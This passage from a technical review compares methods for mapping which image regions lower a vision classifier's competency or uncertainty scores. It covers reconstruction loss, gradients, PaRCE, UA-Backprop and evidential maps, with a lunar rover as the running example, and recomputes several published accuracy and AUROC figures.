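Segment masking keeps one segment, hides the rest of the image and computes the score of the resulting image. The method treats segments with low scores as the cause of the low competency. Pohland and Tomlin tried blurring the rest of the image, adding noise to it, and replacing its pixels with zeros, ones, average values or random values, and they used whichever worked best. But a single segment surrounded by filler is an unfamiliar image whatever the segment shows, so the scores may depend partly on the filler.

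Pixel perturbation hides one segment and keeps the rest. Suppose an image with an astronaut has a score of 0.20. The map gives the astronaut a high value if hiding it raises the score to 0.75, and gives a patch of ground a low value if hiding it leaves the score at 0.20. The method can miss objects that come in pairs. For example, if there are two astronauts, hiding one leaves the other in view, so the score stays low. The same can happen if the segmentation algorithm splits one astronaut into a helmet and a suit.

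Competency gradients measure how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Pohland and Tomlin compute the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel and average the derivatives over each segment. One calculation yields all the derivatives, whereas masking and perturbation need a new score for every segment. However, the effect of a tiny change in shade may differ from the effect of removing the object.

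To compute reconstruction loss, Pohland and Tomlin hide each segment in turn by setting its pixels to one, then use an autoencoder to reconstruct the original image from the classifier's feature vector. They compare the reconstructed segment with the original. A large difference suggests that the classifier's features don't capture what was in the segment, so the map marks it as unfamiliar.

| Method | What it needs from the competency score |
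|---|---|
| Cropping, masking, perturbation | Any score that one can compute for an altered image |
| Gradients | A score that is differentiable with respect to the pixels |
| Reconstruction loss | Nothing |

Replacing the product score with an ensemble's epistemic estimate would therefore change the maps from the first four methods but not the map from reconstruction loss. The gradient method works with the product score because both logistic regressions are differentiable. A score based on ranks or counts, such as the share of familiar images that lie farther from the training data, would need a smooth approximation before the gradient method could use it.

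### When one view has two problems

Suppose the camera captures a crater rim and an astronaut. The predicted class has a probability of $p = 0.55$ if the view is in-distribution, and the view is in-distribution with probability $q = 0.20$, so the product score is 0.11. Suppose hiding the astronaut would raise $q$ to 0.98, and hiding the rim would raise $p$ to 0.97.

| Hidden segment | $p$ | $q$ | Score | Increase |
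|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | |
| Astronaut | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.539 | 0.429 |
| Crater rim | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.194 | 0.084 |

A perturbation map would give the astronaut a value about five times that of the rim. If the astronaut were stranger and $q$ were 0.02, the ratio would be about 63, and the rim would look harmless.

Gradients behave similarly. For small changes $dp$ and $dq$, the score changes by

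$$d(pq) = q\,dp + p\,dq$$

The factor $q$ multiplies any change in ambiguity, so a very unfamiliar object shrinks the derivatives for the ambiguous part of the scene. The map of a product score therefore tends to show the unfamiliar object and hide the ambiguous crater rim, even when both matter to the vehicle. A separate map for each source of uncertainty would avoid this problem.

### Results on the moon, road signs and a park

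Pohland and Tomlin tested all five methods on the lunar images, the German speed-limit signs and the park photographs. In each test image, they marked by hand every pixel that belonged to something absent from the training set. These unfamiliar regions were astronauts and human-made structures in the lunar images, the digit 2 in "20" on the signs, and the area around the pavilion in the park photographs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unfamiliar pixels that a method marks, and the true negative rate is the share of familiar pixels that it leaves unmarked.

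| Method | Lunar: accuracy | Lunar: TPR | Signs: accuracy | Signs: TPR | Park: accuracy | Park: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71.3% | 70.0% | 22.2% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| Masking | 84.0% | 33.1% | 47.6% | 20.3% | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| Perturbation | 83.5% | 29.7% | 83.8% | 32.2% | 37.7% | 22.5% |
| Gradients | 82.2% | 51.3% | 84.0% | 61.0% | 77.1% | 81.1% |
| Reconstruction | 96.2% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 75.6% | 79.4% |

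Reconstruction loss was clearly the best method on the lunar images. Masking often gave unfamiliar objects lower values than the ground, and perturbation missed several objects. Even the two best methods had trouble with the signs. The unfamiliar 2 looks much like the familiar 3, and the gradient method often gave the 0 a higher value than the 2. In the park, both methods tended to miss gravel that resembled the dirt and short grass in the training images.

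Gradients and reconstruction loss did about equally well in the park, so Pohland and Tomlin also averaged the two methods' maps. This raised the accuracy to 80.1% and the true positive rate to 90.3%, but the true negative rate fell to 62.3%, lower than with either method alone.

Some of the methods are too slow for a moving vehicle. On a quad-core Intel processor, cropping took 1.5 seconds per lunar image and 24 seconds per sign image. Masking and perturbation took about 0.1 seconds per lunar image but more than 5 seconds per sign image. Gradients took between 0.07 and 0.32 seconds, and reconstruction loss took between 0.05 and 0.11 seconds.

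Pohland and Tomlin also tried ten existing methods for explaining a classifier's prediction, most of them class activation maps, which mark the parts of an image that led the network to its answer. SmoothGrad had the highest accuracy on the lunar images, at 77.5% with a TPR of 18%, and Grad-CAM had the highest in the park, at 46.6% with a TPR of 33%. They conclude that such maps are unsuitable for explaining low competency.

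The road signs are an exception. LayerCAM reached an accuracy of 87.6% there, higher than every competency method except reconstruction loss, with a TPR of 54%. This is probably because the digits determine the class of a speed-limit sign, so a map of what the network used will mark them whether or not they are familiar.

### A blank map is 96% accurate

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because few of the pixels in the sign images are unfamiliar. Let $u$ be the share of unfamiliar pixels and TNR the true negative rate. Then

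$$\text{accuracy} = u\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-u)\cdot\text{TNR}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{\text{TNR}-\text{accuracy}}{\text{TNR}-\text{TPR}}$$

For reconstruction loss on the signs, the TNR is 93.43%, so

$$u = \frac{93.43-92.19}{93.43-58.14} \approx 0.035$$

Only about 3.5% of the pixels are unfamiliar, so a blank map, which marks nothing, would label about 96% of pixels correctly, compared with 92.2% for the best method. The 3.5% figure is approximate because it is calculated from published rates that are averages over images, but the rows for the other four methods give similar values, from 3.1% to 3.6%.

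For most methods, the same calculation gives about 15% unfamiliar pixels in the lunar images and about 65% in the park images. It fails for a few rows, probably because averaging over images distorts it when the TPR and TNR are close. A map that marked no pixels would therefore score about 85% on the lunar images, and only reconstruction loss does better. In the park, a map that marked every pixel would score about 65%, so the 77.1% for gradients is 12 points higher.

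Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the TNR, is more informative. Any map that marks everything or nothing gets 50%.

| Method | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71% | 38% | 33% |
| Masking | 63% | 34% | 36% |
| Perturbation | 61% | 59% | 45% |
| Gradients | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Reconstruction | 94% | 76% | 77% |
| Gradients and reconstruction averaged | | | 76% |
| Best prediction-explaining method | 57% | 71% | 54% |

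Reconstruction loss has the highest balanced accuracy on all three data sets, including the park, where gradients had the higher accuracy. Cropping had the lowest accuracy on the moon, but its balanced accuracy there is slightly higher than that of gradients. In the park, the average of two maps no longer beats reconstruction loss alone, because it marks more of the familiar area as well as more of the unfamiliar area. Masking has a balanced accuracy far below 50% on the signs and in the park, so swapping its marked and unmarked pixels would improve it.

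An operator would also want to know what share of the marked pixels are unfamiliar. For reconstruction loss on the signs, only 26% are. Of every 10,000 pixels, about 350 are unfamiliar and the method marks 203 of them, but it also marks about 630 of the 9,650 familiar ones. This is far better than the 3.5% expected from marking pixels at random, but most of the marked area is still outside the 2.

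### The labels reward maps of unfamiliarity

Only unfamiliar pixels count as positives in this test, although the score is supposed to cover ambiguity as well. Suppose an astronaut fills 5% of a view and an ambiguous crater rim fills 10%. A map that marked both exactly would explain a low combined score well, but its accuracy would be 90% because the rim would count as an error. A map that marked only the astronaut would get 100%, and a blank map would get 95%.

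The test therefore can't show whether a map finds ambiguous regions. It favours reconstruction loss, which is high wherever the autoencoder reconstructs the image poorly and doesn't depend on the class probability. Pohland and Tomlin acknowledge that they looked only at OOD images with clearly unfamiliar parts, and leave in-distribution images to future work.

Finding an unfamiliar object is also different from explaining a score. When the gradient method gives the 0 on a sign a higher value than the 2, the map may accurately show that the score depends more on the 0. Judged against the labels, the map is wrong, though the fault may lie with the score. Reconstruction loss can't reveal such a fault because it doesn't use the score. Pohland and Tomlin write that gradients more directly identify the pixels the score depends on, which is one reason they see value in combining the two methods.

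### PaRCE for regions

The map in the navigation experiments came from a later version of reconstruction loss. Pohland and Tomlin again divide the image with the Felzenszwalb algorithm and hide one segment at a time. An inpainting model, a network trained to fill in missing parts of an image, predicts the hidden pixels from the rest of the image. Each segment's loss is its average prediction error.

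The 2024 method used the raw loss, which has no fixed scale. The main change in Regional PaRCE is that it converts the loss to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the losses of segments from held-out familiar images, much as the whole-image formula does. A planner can then apply the same threshold to every image. On the lunar images, Pohland and Tomlin found values close to 1 for most familiar regions and close to 0 for most unfamiliar ones.

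The regional values are calibrated so that their average over the held-out segments matches the classifier's accuracy. But the classifier labels whole views, so a patch of ground has no prediction that could be right or wrong. A regional value of 0.9 is therefore better understood as a measure of familiarity than as a 90% chance of a correct label. The map shows ambiguity only where that ambiguity makes a segment hard to fill in.

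Anomaly localisation is an older field with a similar aim. Its methods can, for example, find scratches on factory parts after training only on undamaged ones. The PaRCE paper compares regional PaRCE with seven anomaly localisation methods. PaDiM models the normal range of image features at each position and marks patches that fall outside it. FastFlow estimates how probable the features are. The student-teacher method trains one network to copy another's features on familiar images, then marks places where their features differ. The table shows how well each method separates unfamiliar pixels from the pixels of in-distribution images, with the false positive rate in brackets for a threshold that detects 95% of the unfamiliar pixels.

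| Method | Lunar AUROC | Signs AUROC | Park AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional PaRCE | 0.98 (6%) | 0.89 (54%) | 0.74 (94%) |
| PaDiM | 0.98 (7%) | 0.86 (42%) | 0.84 (73%) |
| FastFlow | 0.97 (15%) | 0.77 (78%) | 0.83 (72%) |
| Student-teacher | 0.95 (33%) | 0.69 (72%) | 0.92 (39%) |

PaRCE and PaDiM perform about equally well on the lunar images. PaRCE has the highest AUROC on the sign images, although PaDiM raises fewer false alarms. On the park images, PaRCE falls well behind the student-teacher method, and when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, it also marks nearly all the familiar ones. Whole-image PaRCE detects pavilion images with an AUROC of 0.98, so in the park it can recognise that a scene is unfamiliar but can't reliably show which parts are unfamiliar. PaRCE takes 0.12 to 0.30 seconds to map each image, compared with 0.014 for the student-teacher method and about 0.025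 for PaDiM.

A rover has to tell the pavilion from the grass in the same photograph, which is harder than telling it from the pixels of in-distribution images. The most useful published figure for this comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the true and false positive rates at any threshold. In the park images, PaRCE's gap is 45 percentage points when unfamiliar pixels are compared with pixels from in-distribution images, but only 16 when they are compared with familiar pixels in the pavilion images. The student-teacher method's gap falls from 67 to 34. In the lunar images, PaRCE's gap is still 87 points when both kinds of pixels come from the same images, the largest of any method.

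The AUROC values for pixels within the same images need more caution because they conflict with these gaps. In the park, the paper gives the student-teacher method a false positive rate of 39% at a TPR of 95%, a gap of 56 points, but the largest gap at any threshold is supposed to be 34. On the moon, PatchCore, another of the seven methods, has a gap of 94 points against in-distribution pixels and an AUROC of 0.59. These can't both be right, because a gap of 94 points guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.94. The student-teacher method is ahead of PaRCE in the park on either measure, but PatchCore may be much better than its AUROC suggests.

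### How segmentation limits a map

Every pixel in a segment gets the same value, so a map can be no more precise than its segments, whichever competency score is used. Suppose a segment contains the 350 pixels of an unfamiliar digit and 650 pixels of the sign around it. If the map marks the segment, 65% of the marked pixels are false alarms, and if it doesn't, it misses the whole digit.

The Felzenszwalb algorithm is fast and needs no training, but it segments images by colour and doesn't recognise objects. It worked well on the simulated moon images, where a scene consists of a few distinct regions. On the sign and park images, it often produced segments that didn't match anything a person would pick out.

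Segment size probably affects the loss too. The inpainting model fills in the middle of a large segment from distant pixels, so even ordinary ground may get a high loss. Foliage is hard to fill in at any segment size, because the surrounding leaves don't determine the hidden ones.

Pohland and Tomlin think segmentation is the likely reason for PaRCE's poor results in the park, and they suggest using an algorithm designed for the kind of scene. That would probably help, but two other results suggest that segmentation isn't the whole explanation. PaDiM and FastFlow don't segment the image, and they also do much worse in the park than on the moon. The 2024 reconstruction method used the same segmentation algorithm as PaRCE and had a gap of 53 points between its true and false positive rates in the park, though this comparison is rough because the two papers average their results differently.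 Running PaRCE on hand-drawn segments would show how much of the problem comes from the algorithm.

Poor segments harm the rover's path selection because the planner discards any path through a region with a low value. If the algorithm joins an astronaut's boots to a long strip of smooth ground and the joined segment gets a low value, the planner discards every path across the strip, even those far from the astronaut.

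## How separate measures change the regions that are blamed

A better segmentation algorithm could separate the astronaut's boots from the strip of ground, but the map would still depend on the score it explains.

### A combined map is a weighted sum of two maps

The product score $S = pq$ multiplies the class probability $p$ by the in-distribution probability $q$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is $\nabla S = q\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla q$. A gradient map of $S$ is therefore the sum of a map of $p$ weighted by $q$ and a map of $q$ weighted by $p$. For image A, the crater rim with $p = 0.55$ and $q = 0.98$, the map of $p$ gets nearly twice the weight of the map of $q$. This is sensible because the problem in this view is ambiguity. For image B, the weights are reversed.

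However, the two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose that lightening one pixel in the rim's shadow makes the ground easier to classify but the view less typical. The derivative of $p$ is 0.055 and the derivative of $q$ is −0.098. The combined derivative is then

$$0.98 \times 0.055 + 0.55 \times (-0.098) = 0.0539 - 0.0539 = 0$$

The combined map gives this pixel the same value as one that affects neither $p$ nor $q$. A pixel with derivatives of 0.01 for $p$ and 0 for $q$ would get a higher value, even though both of its derivatives are smaller in size. Adding the absolute values of the two terms would avoid the cancellation, but the sum still wouldn't show which source of uncertainty the pixel affects.

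Taking the logarithm of the score makes the two contributions add without weights that mix them:

$$\nabla \ln S = \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla q}{q}$$

For the pixel in the shadow, this is 0.1 − 0.1, which is still 0 because $\nabla \ln S$ equals $\nabla S / S$. The logarithm rescales the whole gradient map without changing its pattern.

The logarithm is more useful for maps made by hiding segments. The view of a rim and an astronaut in the previous section had $p = 0.55$ and $q = 0.20$. Hiding the astronaut raised $q$ to 0.98, and hiding the rim raised $p$ to 0.97.

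| Hidden segment | Increase in $S$ | Increase in $\ln p$ | Increase in $\ln q$ | Increase in $\ln S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut | 0.429 | 0 | 1.589 | 1.589 |
| Crater rim | 0.084 | 0.567 | 0 | 0.567 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.567 | 1.589 | 2.157 |

Unlike the increases in $S$, the increases in $\ln S$ are additive. With the logarithm, the rim's value also doesn't depend on how strange the astronaut is. If $q$ started at 0.02 instead of 0.20, hiding the rim would raise $S$ by only 0.008, but it would still raise $\ln S$ by 0.567. The logarithm is therefore the better choice for an engineer who can store only one map, although separating the two problems takes the columns for $p$ and $q$.

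An ensemble's total entropy is the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic estimates, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Here too, gradients with opposite signs can cancel, and if one estimate is much larger than the other, its map will usually dominate the combined map.

### Adding up gradients along a path

To look beyond tiny changes, integrated gradients, a popular way of explaining predictions, adds up gradients along a series of images that starts from a reference image, often a black one, and ends at the real image. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, apply it to the entropy $H$ of a prediction. If $\gamma(t)$ is the image at step $t$ of the path, pixel $i$ gets the value

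$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt$$

The values of all the pixels add up to the difference in entropy between the real image and the reference.

On a straight path from a black image, a pixel that is black in the real image never changes, so its attribution is always zero. This would rule out most lunar shadows as a cause of uncertainty. The images along the path are also faded versions of the scene, unlike anything in the training data, and the network's gradients on them are noisy.

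Perez and colleagues replace the black reference with a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that the network classifies with near certainty. To find it, they use a variational autoencoder, whose short codes follow a known distribution, so any typical code decodes to a plausible image. They search for a code whose decoded image resembles the original and gets the same predicted class with almost no entropy. They then find the code that best reproduces the original, decode points on the line between the two codes, and integrate along the resulting series of images. A short straight path at the end corrects for reconstruction errors.

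To test the maps, they blur the pixels that contribute most to the entropy and record its largest relative reduction so far. The table shows this reduction at the 5% point of the curve for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and two tasks on photographs of faces. CLUE is an older method that compares the original image directly with a less uncertain version.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Bags under the eyes |
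|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path, plain reference | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.076 | 0.117 |
| Straight path, counterfactual reference | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.176 | 0.153 |
| Decoded path, counterfactual reference | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.318 | 0.173 |
| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

Most of the improvement on digits and clothing comes from the counterfactual reference. The decoded path helps on faces, where a straight path is more likely to pass through implausible images. Grouping pixels into segments with the Felzenszwalb algorithm made the results worse. On smiles, for example, it reduced the best method's value from 0.318 to 0.179. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the lack of separate objects in these images, so grouping may not have the same effect on lunar scenes.

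The same method can produce separate aleatoric and epistemic maps. Integrating the average entropy of the sampled networks gives the aleatoric map, and subtracting this from the total entropy map gives the epistemic map. The counterfactual reference has almost zero total entropy, and neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part can be negative, so both are almost zero at the reference. Each map therefore adds up to the image's estimate for that type of uncertainty.

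Perez and colleagues show such maps for cats, dogs and digits, but they run the blurring test only on total entropy. Their results therefore support the combined map, while the two separate maps are only illustrations.

The method would also have trouble with an astronaut. An autoencoder trained on empty terrain would probably reconstruct the view without the astronaut, so the short corrective path would have to fade the astronaut in, passing through the kind of half-transparent image that the method is designed to avoid.

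### Passing uncertainty back through the network

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presents UA-Backprop, a method that needs no autoencoder. It starts from the entropy decomposition of a five-network ensemble and divides the chosen uncertainty estimate among the pixels in three steps.

Each class contributes one term to the entropy formula, so the estimate first splits into one amount per class. Within each network, the method then passes these amounts from the softmax probabilities back to the raw scores, and most of a class's amount goes to that class's own score. Finally, it spreads the amount at each raw score over the pixels that influence the score. This last step uses FullGrad, which combines the gradients for the pixels with those for the network's internal constants. If $M_{n,c}$ is the resulting map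 for class $c$ in network $n$, scaled to add up to 1, and $w_{n,c}$ is the amount of uncertainty assigned to that score, the final map is

$$M = \frac1N \sum_n \sum_c w_{n,c}\, M_{n,c}$$

No pixel can get a negative value, and the values add up to the estimate.

This design limits how much the separate maps can differ. The maps $M_{n,c}$ are the same whether one explains aleatoric, epistemic or total uncertainty, and only the weights change. For example, the two networks from an earlier section predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for smooth ground and a crater edge. The aleatoric estimate is 0.325 nats and the epistemic estimate is 0.368 nats, each split evenly between the two classes. The epistemic weights are therefore all 13% larger than the aleatoric ones, and the two separate maps have the same pattern. The separate maps can differ in pattern only if the two kinds of uncertainty fall on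 different classes, such as when every network splits its probability between smooth and bumpy ground while the networks give different probabilities for the inside of a crater.

In one of two tests of the epistemic map, Wang and colleagues took the images with the highest epistemic estimates and blurred the 2% of pixels with the highest values. This reduced the median epistemic estimate by 65% on MNIST and 63% on CIFAR-10, but by only 20% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as either. They chose the blur strength for each image to minimise its uncertainty, which makes the reductions look as large as possible. The marked pixels do matter, though, because using random maps instead reduced the estimate by only 2% on MNIST and 1% on house numbers.

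The patch test replaced a 10-by-10 patch of each image with the same patch from another training image. It kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most and placed a box of the same size where the uncertainty map had the highest average value. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the patch is more than half of the area that the two cover together. UA-Backprop found the patch in 29% of the CIFAR-10 images, 38% of the CIFAR-100 images and 12% of the house numbers. A randomly placed box would succeed less than 5% of the time, so the map contains information about the patch's location. It still misses the patch in most images, even though the test kept only those where the patch raised uncertainty most.

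Wang and colleagues don't give the aleatoric and total maps a comparable test. They exclude the aleatoric map from the blurring test because blurring is likely to increase aleatoric uncertainty. In their example digits, the aleatoric map tends to mark the outlines. The total map looks much the same, because the aleatoric estimate is often far larger than the epistemic one. For the rover, a map of total entropy would tend to hide the astronaut, whereas the product score's map tended to hide the ambiguous rim.

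Testing an aleatoric map requires a method other than blurring. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Iversen and colleagues generated artificial data with a known amount of noise in each feature and checked whether their explanations marked the noisy features. It also mentions a comparison by Patro and colleagues with maps on which people had marked the uncertain areas. Either approach could work for terrain. For example, labellers could outline the part of a view that made them hesitate.

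### Maps of missing and conflicting evidence

The evidential networks described earlier output vacuity, which measures a lack of evidence, and dissonance, which measures conflict between classes. Jeong and colleagues turn both into maps, which they call Uncertainty Activation Maps. For each class $k$, they compute a FullGrad map and scale it to a range from 0 to 1. Call the result $G_k$. The vacuity map is

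$$u(x,y) = 1 - \sum_k b_k\,G_k(x,y)$$

where $b_k$ is the belief mass of class $k$ for the whole image.

The dissonance map compares every pair of classes with a belief mass above 0.1. The published formula multiplies a measure of how similar the two classes' values are by their average value and their average belief mass. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the product simplifies to

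$$\frac{b_i+b_j}{2}\,\min\big(G_i(x,y),\,G_j(x,y)\big)$$

and the map averages this over all pairs. A pixel therefore gets a high dissonance value only if both classes rely on it.

Suppose the network has equally strong evidence for smooth ground and a crater edge, with belief masses of 0.49 each and a vacuity of 0.02.

| Part of the view | $G$ for smooth | $G$ for edge | Vacuity map | Dissonance map |
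|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, used only for "smooth" | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Rim, used for both classes | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Black sky, used for neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sky gets the highest possible vacuity, although the image as a whole has almost none. The vacuity map marks whatever the network doesn't use as evidence, which includes harmless background as well as an astronaut. It would be safer to read the map as showing unused pixels than as showing what makes the image unfamiliar.

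The dissonance map can miss conflicts between evidence in separate parts of an image. In one example, Jeong and colleagues give a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist to a network that has no class for statues. The belief mass is 0.47 for "parachute" and 0.33 for "church", and the dissonance is 0.65. The parachutist supports "parachute" and the statue supports "church". Jeong and colleagues locate the conflict on these two objects, but their formula gives zero to any pixel that supports only one of the classes. A faint overlap may look stronger once the display rescales the map. The map could miss a conflict at a crater rim in the same way if the flat half of the view supports "smooth" and the shadowed half supports "crater edge".

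Another example, a brain scan, has belief masses of 0.49 and 0.36 and a published vacuity of 0.37. The three values should add up to 1, so they can't all be right.

To test the maps, Jeong and colleagues delete pixels in order of their value, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. They use five data sets and make each kind of map with FullGrad, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. The table gives the average difference in effect between the two orders, which should be positive for belief and dissonance and negative for vacuity.

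| Map | FullGrad | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Vacuity | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Dissonance | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

All the signs are as expected, but the result for vacuity adds little to the result for belief. Jeong and colleagues tested correctly classified images with the highest belief. When one class has nearly all the belief mass, the vacuity map is nearly the reverse of the belief map, so deleting the pixels with the lowest vacuity first means deleting the best evidence first. The network's resulting uncertainty confirms that this evidence mattered, but not that the high-vacuity pixels caused any uncertainty. Deleting the high-vacuity pixels first also seems to have made the network less certain in 14 of the 15 combinations of data set and attribution method, whereas removing a cause of uncertainty should make it more certain.

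The dissonance test is more direct but has very little data on two of the five sets. Only five digits and 33 brain scans had any dissonance, probably in part because of the preference for high-belief images. Photographs and house numbers provide better evidence, with differences of 0.05 to 0.23.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their method spreads the whole image's belief masses over its pixels. If a dog's face alone would give a belief of 0.9 and its body alone 0.3, the map can't recover those two values. They suggest dividing the image into segments and running the network on each one, which would require 50 forward passes for 50 segments.

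### Models that predict for every pixel or object

A segmentation network outputs class probabilities for every pixel, so an engineer can apply the entropy decomposition to each pixel and map the results without an attribution method. The map shows where the output is uncertain, but it does not identify which part of the input caused the uncertainty. If an astronaut's shadow makes the ground hard to label, the per-pixel map highlights the ground, while an attribution map might highlight the astronaut.

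An object detector predicts the class and the bounding box of each object. Box coordinates are numbers, so variance replaces entropy. Network $n$ predicts a value $m_n$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$ for each coordinate, and the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n \sigma_n^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n (m_n-\bar m)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average prediction. If bushes hide the left side of a box, every network may predict the same edge with a large variance. If the object is unfamiliar, the networks may place the edge in different positions.

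The usual reference for such maps is a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* Jeong and colleagues cite it both for networks that predict a variance alongside each output, which show aleatoric uncertainty, and for heatmaps of the variation between dropout runs, which show epistemic uncertainty. The network learns the variance from the training loss

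$$\frac{(y-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\ln\sigma^2$$

where $y$ is the true value. A larger variance reduces the penalty for a given error but adds to the second term. If the squared error is 4 on average for a certain kind of pixel, the loss is lowest when the network predicts a variance of 4 there.

Aleatoric maps should mark object outlines, because labellers don't draw them in exactly the same place. If the outline of a rock varies between labellers with a standard deviation of two pixels, a pixel on the average outline is labelled "rock" half the time and has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The entropy falls to 0.62 one pixel away and 0.11 four pixels away, so the map shows a bright band a few pixels wide.

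The same band explains why distant objects can look uncertain throughout. When a rock covers 40 by 40 pixels, 19% of its pixels lie within two pixels of the outline, compared with 89% when it is far away and covers only 6 by 6. Distance estimates also become more sensitive to pixel errors as objects get farther away. Suppose the rover has two cameras, and an object's distance in metres is 100 divided by the number of pixels by which its position differs between the two images. Underestimating that difference by one pixel changes a distance of 5 metres to 5.3 metres, but a distance of 50 metres to 100.

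Epistemic maps, by contrast, should mark the whole interior of an unfamiliar object. The training images never determined what the networks should output for a spacesuit, so each network may label it differently. If the training set contains thousands of outlines of distant rocks, the networks should make similar predictions along such an outline, even though each prediction is uncertain.

*Dense Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) offers some support for the expectation about outlines. It uses an ensemble of five decoders, the parts of the network that produce the final map, to find objects that stand out from their background and objects camouflaged against it. In its maps for camouflaged objects, the aleatoric estimate usually concentrates on the outline, where labelling noise is common. This observation comes from example images, as does the similar one about digits by Wang and colleagues.

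There is less reason to expect aleatoric maps to stay dark inside unfamiliar objects. Kendall and Gal wrote that "aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for out-of-data examples", but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* calls this claim misleading. A network's output for a spacesuit is an extrapolation, and nothing in the training forces it to be confident. If two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for a pixel in the middle of the suit, the aleatoric estimate is almost as high as the epistemic one, so both maps are bright there.

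A numerical test of the pattern would need two comparisons for each map. The first compares pixels near the outlines of familiar objects with pixels in their interiors, where the aleatoric map should have a high AUROC. The second compares the interiors of unfamiliar and familiar objects, where the epistemic map should have a high AUROC and the aleatoric map should be close to 0.5. The test should leave out the outlines of unfamiliar objects because both kinds of uncertainty are likely to be high there. Simulated images would be easy to label, but *ValUES* found that results from them may not carry over to real images.

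### The measure or the attribution method

Two maps of the same image can differ because they explain different measures or because they use different attribution methods. An engineer who compares a gradient map of $p$ with a reconstruction map of unfamiliarity changes both the measure and the method, so they can't tell which change made the marked regions differ.

The attribution method alone can make a large difference. On the brain scans, Jeong and colleagues' difference for vacuity was −0.04 with FullGrad and −0.62 with integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues varied the last step of UA-Backprop but still explained epistemic uncertainty. Depending on the version, blurring 2% of the pixels removed 52% to 67% of the uncertainty on MNIST and 53% to 63% on house numbers, and the best version differed between the two datasets.

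They also varied the measure in a different test, which used the maps to direct a new network's attention during training and then measured its accuracy. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy was 36.5% with epistemic maps, 37.4% with aleatoric maps and 35.1% with total maps, compared with 31.6% without any map. On MNIST, the three kinds of map were within 0.4 points of one another. The measure seems to matter little here, but the test can't show whether the maps marked the same regions. UA-Backprop also builds all three kinds from the same class maps.

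Schiller and colleagues add a third factor, how the ensemble's predictions are produced. They compare Monte Carlo dropout with Monte Carlo dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of activations. They explain each prediction separately and give every pixel the variance of its values across the explanations. Their only uncertainty measure is the variance of the predictions. The paper calls this predictive uncertainty, but it is the epistemic part of the variance decomposition described earlier.

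Cancellation can make the product score's gradient map miss a pixel that matters. With this way of making maps, it can also cause pixels to be marked in an image with no uncertainty. Suppose two pixels contribute 0.2 and −0.2 to one prediction and −0.2 and 0.2 to the next. The contributions add up to zero both times, so the prediction's variance is zero. Both pixels still get a positive value because the map leaves out the covariance between them.

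On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues tested four attribution methods by blurring the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring the area under the resulting uncertainty curve, where lower is better. Across the four methods, the area was between 0.745 and 0.749 with dropout and between 0.490 and 0.512 with dropconnect. The estimator seemed to affect the result much more than the attribution method did, but this may only reflect a difference in how the two uncertainty estimates respond to blurring, since dropout acted on several layers and dropconnect only on the last one.

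On a table of wine measurements, the attribution method mattered far more. When Schiller and colleagues repeated the calculation with different random seeds, the three methods based on gradients or on passing relevance back through the layers ranked the features almost identically each time, with correlations of at least 0.96. With SHAP, which they estimated by random sampling, the correlation was close to zero. When a method's maps change this much between seeds, a difference between its aleatoric and epistemic maps is not evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty come from different features.

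A fair comparison would use one ensemble and one set of images, and combine every measure with every attribution method. Three measures (aleatoric, epistemic and total) and three methods would give nine maps per image. Repeating these with a second ensemble would show how much the maps vary by chance. If maps of different measures had a rank correlation of 0.9 when the method was the same, and maps from different methods had a correlation of 0.4 when the measure was the same, the choice of method would matter more than the choice of measure. If the repeats also had a correlation of only 0.9 with the original maps, there would be no sign that the measure matters.

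Correlations can show whether the maps differ but not which is right. Testing that would require images with marked regions of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, such as a crater rim that labellers disagree about and an astronaut that is missing from the training set. The aleatoric map should highlight the rim and the epistemic map should highlight the astronaut, whichever attribution method is used.

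| Work | Measures | Attribution methods | What the comparison lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* | One combined score | Five | A second measure and marked ambiguous regions |
| Wang and colleagues | Three | Four | One test that varies both |
| Jeong and colleagues | Belief, vacuity and dissonance | Three | The same formula for every measure and marked regions |
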